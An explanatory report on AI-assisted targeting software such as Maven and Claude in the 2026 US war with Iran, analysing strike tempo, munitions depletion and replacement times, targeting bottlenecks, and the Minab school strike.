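# AI-accelerated military operations and the limits of logistics and strategy

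## What does it mean to fight faster than a war can be sustained?

Operational tempo is the rate at which an armed force carries out military actions. In an air campaign, it is usually measured by the number of targets struck per day. Armed forces have begun to raise that number with artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts through drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages, picks out possible targets and ranks them for a human to approve. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces alone struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude were recommending targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", according to a description quoted by Fortune (2026).

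Much else in a war has not sped up. Aircraft still need maintenance and crews still need sleep. A factory takes years to replace a few hundred cruise missiles, and nobody can schedule when an enemy government will give in. Staffs with AI software may raise the pace of operations because it is the one thing they can easily raise, neglect the slower limits, and leave their country worse off.

### Targets, weapons and supply

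In the military's targeting cycle, or kill chain, people identify a target, confirm the identification, match the target with a weapon and an aircraft or ship, approve the attack, carry it out, and check the result (battle damage assessment). Analysts, commanders and legal advisers all take part. The trade site i-HLS notes that the tempo of operations has often depended on how quickly these people could process and validate information. AI is meant to shorten this part of the work.

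This kind of software is older than the current wave of AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, define decision-support systems as "model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers" and date them to the 1970s. Early versions used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Both make recommendations, and a person formally decides. The value of that formal role is disputed because people tend to trust automated advice too readily. Wood and colleagues also list weaker strategic thinking among the concerns that researchers have raised.

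Sustainment is everything that keeps a force fighting: munitions, fuel, repair, transport, rest and replacement. Commercial firms try to hold as little stock as possible and have parts arrive just in time. *Logistics Gray Swan* (O'Brien, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains that armed forces instead hold stock just in case. Planners estimate demand from past use and expected scenarios, then typically hold enough stock to meet 95 to 99 percent of it. Whether that stock is enough depends on how well they estimated the rate of use. If a force suddenly strikes several times faster than the scenarios assumed, the same stock lasts fewer days.

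Standoff munitions and interceptors matter most in what follows. Ships, aircraft and ground launchers fire standoff munitions, such as the Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, from beyond the reach of most defences. Interceptors destroy incoming missiles or aircraft; the main American examples are Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's SM-3. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* covers seven munitions that US forces used extensively against Iran and would also need against China, and sorts them into much the same two groups.

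Magazine depth is the number of munitions of a given type that a force has available before resupply. Two simple divisions turn it into time:

- days until empty = stock ÷ munitions fired per day
- years to replace = munitions fired ÷ munitions produced per year

*Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), estimates how quickly munitions were being used up at the start of the Iran war and how long they would take to replace. The US-led coalition fired 375 Tomahawks in four days, a rate that would have emptied the stock in 34 days. At 85 new missiles a year, replacing those 375 takes 53 months. Each day of firing at the opening rate used about thirteen months of Tomahawk production and, for Patriot interceptors, about four and a half months of production. FPRI notes that the opening rate did not last, so the 34 days is not a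 forecast. Of the 35 munition types it tracked, FPRI judged 21 to be in healthy supply and 14 to be critically strained.

Military doctrine divides decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight individual engagements. At the operational level, a headquarters arranges engagements into a campaign. At the strategic level, a government and its senior commanders decide the war's aims and the resources they will commit to it. US doctrine now splits the strategic level into national and theater levels, and the U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* describes the levels as a way of linking tactical actions to national objectives, without sharp boundaries between them. Destroying a radar is a tactical result, while whether the enemy gives up and how many missiles are left in stock two years later are strategic results.

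### Boyd and the case for speed

The modern case for speed owes much to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who spent much of his retirement writing a long set of lecture slides on air combat and military history. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), the posthumous edition of those slides, begins with the dogfight. Boyd wanted an aircraft that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that its pilot could choose when to engage. He generalised from this, arguing that to win, a side should "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as the OODA loop.

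Each side watches what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, then looks again because its own act and the enemy's have changed the situation. A side that completes this cycle faster confronts its opponent with events the opponent has not yet understood. Acting on an outdated picture of the fight, the opponent overreacts to some things and underreacts to others until its organisation collapses into confusion. Boyd's examples include the German blitzkrieg of 1940 and the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 in Korea.

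Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), where they sift raw intelligence for the first two stages and rank options for the third. *Strategic Centaurs*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that because AI can raise the tempo of war, the state that gains the initiative may be able to exploit it decisively.

Boyd cared specifically about speed relative to the enemy and its effect on the enemy's mind. According to INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, people often reduce his idea to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", though Boyd abhorred over-simplifications. The number of targets struck per day doesn't measure relative speed or its effect on the enemy's mind. CSIS reports that on the first day against Iran, US forces worked through a long-standing target list. A force can do that very quickly without learning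 anything new about its opponent.

Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, writes in his introduction that rapidity included knowing when to slow down. He also writes that Boyd saw time and timing as "free goods", weapons that needed no logistical support. That is plausible for the timing of an attack, but it cannot be true of tempo, meaning strikes per day, because every strike uses up a munition and usually some flying hours.

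### Clausewitz and the limit of an attack

A much older theory holds that an attack wears itself out. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz lists the causes. The attacker must occupy territory, guard the roads behind him and besiege fortresses. He loses men to battle and sickness, his depots fall further behind, his efforts slacken and his allies leave. Clausewitz compares a conquering army to a lamp whose flame shrinks as its oil runs low.

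On this account, an attacker gives up military strength immediately to gain advantages that he hopes to use later in peace negotiations. A few attacks lead directly to peace, but most only reach a culminating point, where the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what he holds and wait for peace. If he goes beyond that point, the enemy's reaction is usually more violent than the original attack.

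A competent commander may go too far partly because he has to guess at the strength of both sides, and at whether a first defeat will shatter the enemy or rouse him. Clausewitz also describes momentum. An attacker can pass the culminating point "without being aware of it" and, like a horse pulling a load uphill, may find it easier to go on than to stop. Clausewitz had morale in mind. A steady supply of ready-made targets might have a similar effect, though this is conjecture. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the London think tank RUSI, describes a related pressure in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), where he says the faster tempo left commanders "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

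Clausewitz does not advocate slow war, however. He writes that superior strength is a means, and that if using the last of it would bring the enemy down, "it would be an error not to expend it". He is equally critical of generals who waste good fortune through excessive caution.

His theory also needs some adjustment to apply to missiles. An air campaign holds no ground and besieges no fortresses, and it can pause without stranding an army in hostile country. But it still uses up its supplies, like the oil in the lamp. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, written at the ceasefire, found that the United States had enough missiles to continue the Iran war under any plausible scenario, and placed the risk in future wars. A country could therefore be well short of its culminating point against one enemy but already past it against another.

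### How long each part takes

| What has to happen | Rough time | Evidence from the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate a target | Minutes | AI tools recommended targets at very high speed (Fortune) |
| Fly the strikes and service the aircraft | Days | Maintenance needs helped bring the US pace down to 300–500 targets a day after Day 10 (CSIS) |
| Rest crews and develop new targets | Weeks | Crews needed rest, and new targets took time once the original list ran out (CSIS) |
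| Replace JASSM and PrSM, a ground-launched ballistic missile | Several months to a year | Projected deliveries as of May 2026 (CSIS) |
| Replace SM-3 and SM-6, both naval missiles | About two years | Same projections |
| Replace Tomahawk, THAAD and Patriot | Three years or more | Same projections |
| Opponent's political decision to stop | No fixed time | After three weeks of bombing, Iranian officials showed little sign of wanting a ceasefire (CSIS) |

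The upper rows give only orders of magnitude; CSIS explains why the pace eased but does not give a time for each cause. The replacement times come from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* and depend heavily on how many missiles the factories deliver. *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026) reports that the Navy bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year for a decade and then fired more than 1,000 at Iran. Replacing those at that rate would take more than eleven years, so an estimate near three years assumes much higher output. As for the political decision, the bombing went on for 39 days before a ceasefire, and in November *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described President Trump as still weighing whether to resume the war.

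These delays affect a campaign at different speeds. When aircraft need repair or the target list runs out, the number of strikes visibly falls within days. Slow missile production has no such immediate effect, because crews can draw on a stockpile, firing in minutes missiles that took years to order and build. Until the stockpile runs low, the rate of firing does not depend on the rate of manufacture. Fighting faster than a war can be sustained means using up that stockpile faster than it can be replaced, and the daily strike count does not show how much is left.

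### Four claims

The worry about AI and tempo combines four claims, which the following sections test. Evidence for one claim does not support the others.

1. AI raises the rate of strikes. This would be false if something else set the pace, such as the number of available aircraft or a target list that planners had drawn up years before.

2. A higher rate of strikes draws down resources that are slow to replace. Much depends on the weapon. Once Iran's air defences had weakened, CSIS reports, US forces shifted from missiles at around $3.5 million a shot to guided bombs at under $100,000, and they went on hitting hundreds of targets a day. Interceptors complicate the matter, because the enemy's launches largely determine how many the defender uses. Strikes that destroy launchers could save interceptors.

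3. The software and the people who use it do not count that cost. On paper, at least, planners are supposed to. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) includes among its criteria for reviewing a plan whether the action is "worth the cost", and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes military AI that speeds up deliveries of fuel and ammunition. The claim needs evidence that those who choose targets ignore stocks in practice, perhaps because they work towards a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as targets struck.

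4. The result is worse than a slower campaign would have been. This is the hardest claim to test, since nobody observed the slower campaign. It might have saved missiles for another war. It might also have lasted longer, and among the aims that Boyd's slides draw from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu is to avoid protracted war. Iranian launches fell rapidly after the first four days, in part, CSIS suggests, because US and Israeli forces were attacking the launchers and stockpiles; a slower campaign would probably have left more of them in action for longer.

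## Which parts of a strike does AI speed up, and which stay slow?

Whether AI raises the rate of strikes depends on which steps of the targeting cycle it shortens. The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon founded in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video they had no time to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that the data-integration company Palantir replaced it. Palantir makes the interface. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told Democracy Now! that much of the underlying AI comes from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Other armed forces have comparable software, such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

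### One strike, step by step

Before Project Maven, a staff that wanted to destroy a target such as an enemy missile launcher worked on eight or nine separate computer systems and moved information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said analysts spent about 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

Maven first puts data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals on one map. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024 and has added more since, according to CSIS.

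Computer-vision models then scan the images for the kinds of object they were trained to recognise. When a model detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. This step saves the most labour because there are so many images. An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

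An analyst looks at the box and confirms or rejects the label. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do better, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures for the Iran war. Even when the label is correct, people must still decide whether they may lawfully attack the object and whether it is worth attacking.

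Once they have chosen the launcher as a target, Maven ranks the aircraft, ships or ground units that could hit it. The user picks one, the chain of command approves the request, and the order goes out from the same screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans always make the final decision to shoot. If the user picked an aircraft, it then has to fly to the target, which takes as long as it did before.

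After the strike, drones or satellites observe the site again. Analysts assess the damage and can store their assessment in Maven. RUSI lists this assessment and estimates of collateral damage among the tasks that AI can assist. AI therefore has some part in almost every step that consists of handling information, but it doesn't do physical work such as reloading a ship or servicing an engine.

### What language models add

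Computer vision finds objects in pictures, while the large language model in Maven, which from late 2024 was Anthropic's Claude, works mostly with text and the results of other models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible responses.

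*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander can ask an AI system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. That shortens the gap between rounds of strikes, when staffs used to have some time to think.

Accounts differ on how much Claude did in Iran. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times account fits better with the fact that US forces used a long-standing target list that day. Claude may have sorted and ranked much of that list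 without finding the targets on it.

Staffs used the language tools heavily. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that, during the 38-day campaign, peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his biggest fear was that the department's computing capacity might not keep up. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced, so we can't tell from the figures how many strikes it led to.

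Claude's place in the system is uncertain. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

### What the software weighs when it ranks weapons

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, Maven compares the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the part of Maven that recommends weapons takes into account the most suitable munition, flying time, what each aircraft or launcher is carrying, and where friendly troops are.

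All of these concern the strike at hand. Suppose a ship could hit the launcher with a cruise missile in forty minutes, while an aircraft could hit it with a cheap guided bomb in three hours. A ranking by time puts the cruise missile first, which is right if the launcher is about to fire. But if the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week, choosing the cruise missile would use up a missile that may take years to replace and gain nothing from striking two hours and twenty minutes sooner.

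No public description of Maven shows that it accounts for the national stock of a munition or the time needed to replace it. This alone is weak evidence that it doesn't, since much about the system is secret and it can incorporate other companies' software. Some other planning programs do count stocks.

Better evidence comes from Stanley, whose office oversees Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports his remarks at a conference in September. He pointed to the 13,000 targets that US forces had struck in 38 days and asked whether the Pentagon had the supply chains to keep up such a conflict for months or years. He said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its logistics data all the way back to procurement, which his staff were working on. He was otherwise praising the system, so he had little reason to invent the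 weakness. His remarks don't show that commanders ignored stocks in the Iran war, because they could have checked stocks through other systems or by asking.

### How much faster is it?

The best-known figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco writes that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps developed Maven with Palantir and other firms through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise the whole cycle, from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

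The report is based on interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on observation of one development exercise. It covers how the Army came to build the system and leaves out operational details as unsuitable for publication. It doesn't give the number of targets either cell handled per hour or the number of errors each made. The 2003 cell also faced an enemy who was trying to hide. The comparison is good evidence of a large saving in labour, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio of one hundred to one.

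AI can also save labour without increasing speed. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 at the same pace, the number of strikes stays the same. It rises only if the military assigns the people this frees to work on more targets and has the aircraft and weapons to strike them.

Other figures in circulation have thinner support:

| Claim | Who makes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven allowed a tenfold increase in targets struck in a day | CSIS | The first-day total in Iran, compared with an earlier limit that CSIS does not derive |
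| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the gain from computer vision | An anonymous NGA official, in Manson's book | No published measurement |
| Maven can nominate 1,000 targets an hour | Sandboxx | Probably an Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco reports as a hope |

The Army's goal covered decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. Palantir's Chad Wahlquist has also said that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 intelligence officers. He was citing statistics he had seen, quite possibly the same comparison from the 18th Airborne Corps, so his remark adds little evidence.

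Individual steps in a strike have sped up far more than the whole process. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that passing targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute, which is more than 700 times faster. Even if CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, the number of strikes has risen far less than 700-fold.

Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

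### Bottlenecks

A process with several stages can go no faster than its slowest stage, the bottleneck. The example below uses invented numbers for an air force before and after it adopts AI.

| Stage | Targets per day before AI | Targets per day with AI | Daily backlog with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate | 50 | 1,000 | – |
| Validate | 80 | 600 | 400 nominations not validated |
| Fly the strike | 400 | 400 | 200 validated targets not struck |
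| Assess the result | 100 | 100 | 300 strikes not assessed |
| **Targets struck** | **50** | **400** | |

At first the air force can strike only 50 targets a day because its analysts can't find more, so most of its flying capacity goes unused. AI then makes nomination twenty times faster and validation seven and a half times faster. Strikes rise eightfold to 400 a day, the most that the available flights allow. Better software would not increase strikes any further.

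If AI had sped up nomination alone, output would have risen only to 80 targets, the most that the staff could validate. Their commanders would then have had good reason to hurry them. If the same people, working the same hours, validate 600 targets instead of 80, each target gets less than a seventh of the time it did before. Some of the lost time was probably waste, since analysts no longer have to fetch data from several systems. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, is more pessimistic. Quoted in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, he calls the time that operators have to review targets "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes to follow. Error rates from before and after Maven would help to resolve this disagreement, but the Pentagon has not published them.

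Unlike the other stages, assessment doesn't hold the campaign back when it is slow, because an aircraft can strike the next target before anyone has assessed the last. In the example, the air force assesses only 100 of its 400 daily strikes. It may bomb some ruins twice and leave some working launchers alone, and it won't learn which of the unassessed targets were mistakes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A language model that drafts the next target list from damage reports would have reports on only a quarter of the strikes.

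Meanwhile, 200 validated targets a day join a queue, and after ten days 2,000 are waiting. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives a simple way to turn the length of a queue into a waiting time:

- number waiting = rate of flow × average time spent waiting

On the tenth day, 2,000 targets are waiting and 400 leave the queue each day. If the air force strikes targets in the order they arrived, a target that joins that day waits 2,000 ÷ 400 = 5 days. The queue keeps growing, so a target that joins on the twentieth day waits ten days. Little's law, which gives this formula, strictly applies to long-run averages in a queue that is not growing.

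In that time the information about the target gets older. A bridge will still be there after five days, but a mobile launcher may have moved and a family may be living in an abandoned barracks. Staffs can put the most urgent targets first, but the others then wait even longer.

If the air force in the example validated only 400 new targets a day, it would fly just as many strikes and build up no queue of validated targets. Its analysts would have a third of their time free to recheck targets shortly before the aircraft take off or assess strikes afterwards. But a commander who judges the targeting staff by how many targets they approve would see their output fall by a third.

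### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iran first reported 168 deaths, then lowered the figure to 156 in April. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead and concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and that there were reasonable grounds to consider this a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

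The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, sometime between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the building got three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. By February 2026, anyone could have seen from public satellite images that it was a civilian building.

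The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found it responsible. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, said in July that military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an event. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The account of the cause below therefore relies on journalists and their mostly anonymous sources.

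The Defense Intelligence Agency's records reportedly still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used those records to produce the strike coordinates without comparing them with recent images. An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

Accounts of AI's role changed over the year. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. RUSI also called it human error, but thought AI tools were "almost certainly involved" somewhere in the process. As late as May, Klare described AI's role as unclear.

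By the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes's summary of the report. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

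These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An old human mistake in a database went into Maven and came out as a recommendation, which people then approved. None of the accounts describes a computer-vision model mistaking the school for a barracks, or Claude picking it out unprompted. On the present evidence, AI was probably involved and was not the original source of the error. It is impossible to say whether a staff without Maven would have caught it. The label would have been just as wrong, and the US military has bombed wrongly labelled buildings before. But Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and somebody might have used those hours to look at a newer photograph.

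The missiles struck Minab on the first day of the war, so the target had not waited in a wartime queue like the five-day one in the example above. The data were about a decade old because nobody had corrected the entry. But the same arithmetic applies to keeping a target list up to date. In another invented example, if a list has 10,000 entries and analysts recheck ten a day, each entry goes 1,000 days, or nearly three years, between checks. Software that helps a force strike more quickly from the list does not shorten that interval, and if the software also adds entries, the interval grows.

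Another slow stage, the assessment of risk to civilians, was missing. Bloomberg reported that the military specialists who do this before a strike never looked at this site, partly because of staff cuts. People decided to make those cuts, but the case suggests that a stage can be neglected when it takes time and adds nothing to the number of targets struck.

Lewis told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors of this kind, and that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

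Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, because people are slow at comparing old and new images of thousands of sites, and computer vision is well suited to the task. But the analyst's 2019 note already contained the right answer, and a faster check would also have missed that note unless somebody had first connected the two databases.

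## How fast did the United States strike Iran in 2026, and what did it use up?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including the school in Minab, in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The campaign began on 28 February 2026 and ran for 39 days before a ceasefire. Fighting broke out again in June and July, and the two governments still had no settlement in early December. The rate of strikes and the weapons used changed several times over these months.

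### The first 39 days

The Israeli Air Force, fighting alongside the Americans, struck over 750 more targets on the first day. The American pace then slowed, probably because Central Command was conserving scarce long-range missiles, according to CSIS. It rose again between the seventh and tenth days. By then the two air forces had damaged Iran's air defences enough to fly over large parts of the country with few restrictions. After the tenth day, the American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

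CSIS attributes this slower pace to aircraft maintenance and crew rest, and probably also to the time it took to develop new targets as the original list ran out. Targeting software can't reduce the need for maintenance or rest, but Maven is meant to speed up target development. If CSIS is right, developing targets still slowed the campaign. Maven may have been better at sorting known targets than at finding new ones, or Iran may have had fewer targets left worth attacking.

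Official totals allow a rough check on these rates. Admiral Cooper announced on 25 March that US forces had struck their 10,000th target "just hours ago", The Jerusalem Post reported. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the figure of 13,000 in 38 days.

| Date | US targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February (Day 1) | Over 1,000 | – |
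| 25 March (Day 26) | 10,000 | About 360 |
| 6 April (Day 38) | 13,000 | About 250 |

The first average is within CSIS's range, but the second is below it. Even if the final total was nearer 13,500, US forces struck fewer than 300 targets a day in the last twelve days. CSIS published its explanation before this decline, at the start of the fourth week, but the same causes could account for it. Over the whole 38 days, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's rate.

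Some of the larger figures combine American and Israeli strikes. Pentagon officials said the two countries had struck over 15,000 targets by Day 14, or more than 1,000 a day. CSIS estimates from Central Command's releases that Israel accounted for more than half of them. That leaves fewer than 7,500 for the United States, or at most about 535 a day. Cooper put the American count at more than 5,500, according to *CENTCOM chief*, a Times of Israel report from around mid-March.

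None of these figures gives the number of weapons fired, because one target can take several, as the school in Minab did.

### From cruise missiles to guided bombs

In the first days, the United States relied heavily on standoff missiles. Destroyers and submarines fired Tomahawks, which have a range of around 1,000 miles, while bombers and fighters launched JASSMs. CSIS estimated in March that both missiles cost around $3.5 million each, but in April it priced the JASSM at $2.6 million.

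Once Iranian air defences had weakened, aircraft could fly close enough to drop bombs fitted with a Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) kit, which guides an ordinary bomb to its target. A 1,000-pound bomb with the kit costs less than $100,000 and carries as large a payload as a JASSM missile, with similar accuracy. Striking 400 targets with one weapon each would cost about $1.4 billion with missiles at $3.5 million each, and less than $40 million with these bombs.

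The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that US forces fired 375 Tomahawks in the first four days, or about 94 a day. If they fired roughly 1,000 in the whole campaign, as later reports suggest, they fired the other 625 at an average of about 18 a day. Daily Tomahawk use would therefore have fallen by about four-fifths, while US forces went on striking hundreds of targets a day.

US forces fired roughly 2,200 Tomahawks, JASSMs and PrSMs. Even if each had hit a different target, they would account for only about one in six of the 13,000 targets struck, so most of the strikes must have used cheaper weapons. After the first ten days or so, the number of targets struck per day was a poor guide to how quickly the United States was using up its scarce missiles.

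Attacks on air defences made the cheap bombs usable, so the early missiles were not necessarily wasted. Starting with bombs would have meant sending crews over working defences. Some of the missiles probably went to targets that could have waited a week, but the public figures do not show how many.

### What the defence used

Interceptor use depends on what the enemy launches. By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. CSIS compares this with Russia's attacks on Ukraine, which have routinely reached 700 missiles and drones a day; Iran kept up that level for perhaps two or three days.

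American and Gulf forces generally saved their Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles. The Gulf states used helicopters, other aircraft and short-range ground defences against drones, and the United States had cheaper systems built to counter them. Some Gulf governments reported shooting down 80 to 90 percent of what Iran sent. By late March their interceptors were reportedly running low, and CSIS noted that any resupply during the war would have to come from American stocks.

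CSIS gives several possible reasons for the rapid fall in Iranian launches after those first days. The Israeli military said it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by Day 16, and strikes on leaders may have disrupted command. Iran may also have been rationing its remaining missiles. The reason matters for the interceptor stock because missiles that Iran held back may still have to be intercepted later, while destroying launchers permanently reduces the number of interceptors needed.

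By late April, the United States had fired more than 1,200 Patriot missiles, according to internal Pentagon estimates and congressional officials cited in Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026). Each missile costs more than $4 million. CSIS had independently estimated 1,060 to 1,430 from public information, so its method seems to work reasonably well for this missile.

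### A ceasefire that kept breaking

The April ceasefire was shaky from the start. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to send a delegation to Pakistan for mediated talks, and that Vice President JD Vance said no ceasefire goes "without a little bit of choppiness".

The talks stalled. On 10 and 11 June the United States carried out two rounds of airstrikes, and Iran replied with strikes on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). A few days later the two governments reached an interim deal to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, according to ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026).

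Soon after the deal, in late June, a commercial vessel was attacked and US forces struck targets on the Iranian coast in response. Both sides then agreed again to stop, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*. But Iran attacked more ships, and by 9 July US forces had completed two more rounds of retaliation, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026).

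American forces then bombed targets around the strait for 13 days in a row. Iran fired missiles and drones at bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and one ballistic missile got through the defences in Jordan and killed three US soldiers. Park noted in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iran was launching less than it had before April, but that the stock of interceptors was also much smaller. Fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors remained.

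### The July decision

On Friday 24 July, President Trump met his advisers to decide whether to continue bombing around the strait or order a much larger offensive against Iranian military, energy and nuclear sites, which planners thought might last up to two weeks. The day before, he had told Axios that he was considering an attack "bigger than ever before". He paused the bombing around the strait and put the larger attack aside.

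Two pieces of military advice reportedly influenced the president, the first from Cooper. According to two sources cited in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), Cooper said two weeks of strikes had significantly degraded Iran's ability to attack ships and mostly exhausted the designated targets. He saw no point in continuing unless the president returned to major combat operations.

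Cooper was talking about targets around the strait. He also said that 20 percent of the targets designated for Epic Fury had not been struck, and that a return to major operations could finish them. If the 13,000 targets from the spring were the other 80 percent, the full list had about 16,000 targets, with some 3,250 left. At 300 to 500 a day, those would take about 7 to 11 days, roughly the planned length of the offensive. CSIS had thought in March that the original list was running out, so many of the remaining targets were probably added later.

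General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately advised that large-scale combat was feasible but could dangerously reduce the interceptors available in the Middle East, Ynet reported. Park saw no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles in the region. Navy ships carry interceptors that can stop these missiles, but the ships are generally too far away. Defenders might therefore have to take more risks, such as firing fewer interceptors at each incoming missile.

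Cooper was less worried, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes*. He thought the United States could cope with the shortage because its attacks would badly damage Iran's ability to launch missiles. In the same account, Caine saw the shortage as an added risk that did not rule out an attack. The two officers seem to have differed mainly over how many missiles Iran would still fire.

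Trump denied that munitions had anything to do with his decision. He told the Wall Street Journal that no other country had nearly as many munitions and that the United States had many more than it needed. On 3 September he called reports of low stocks "actually treasonous" and wrote that the country had "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition", according to Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026).

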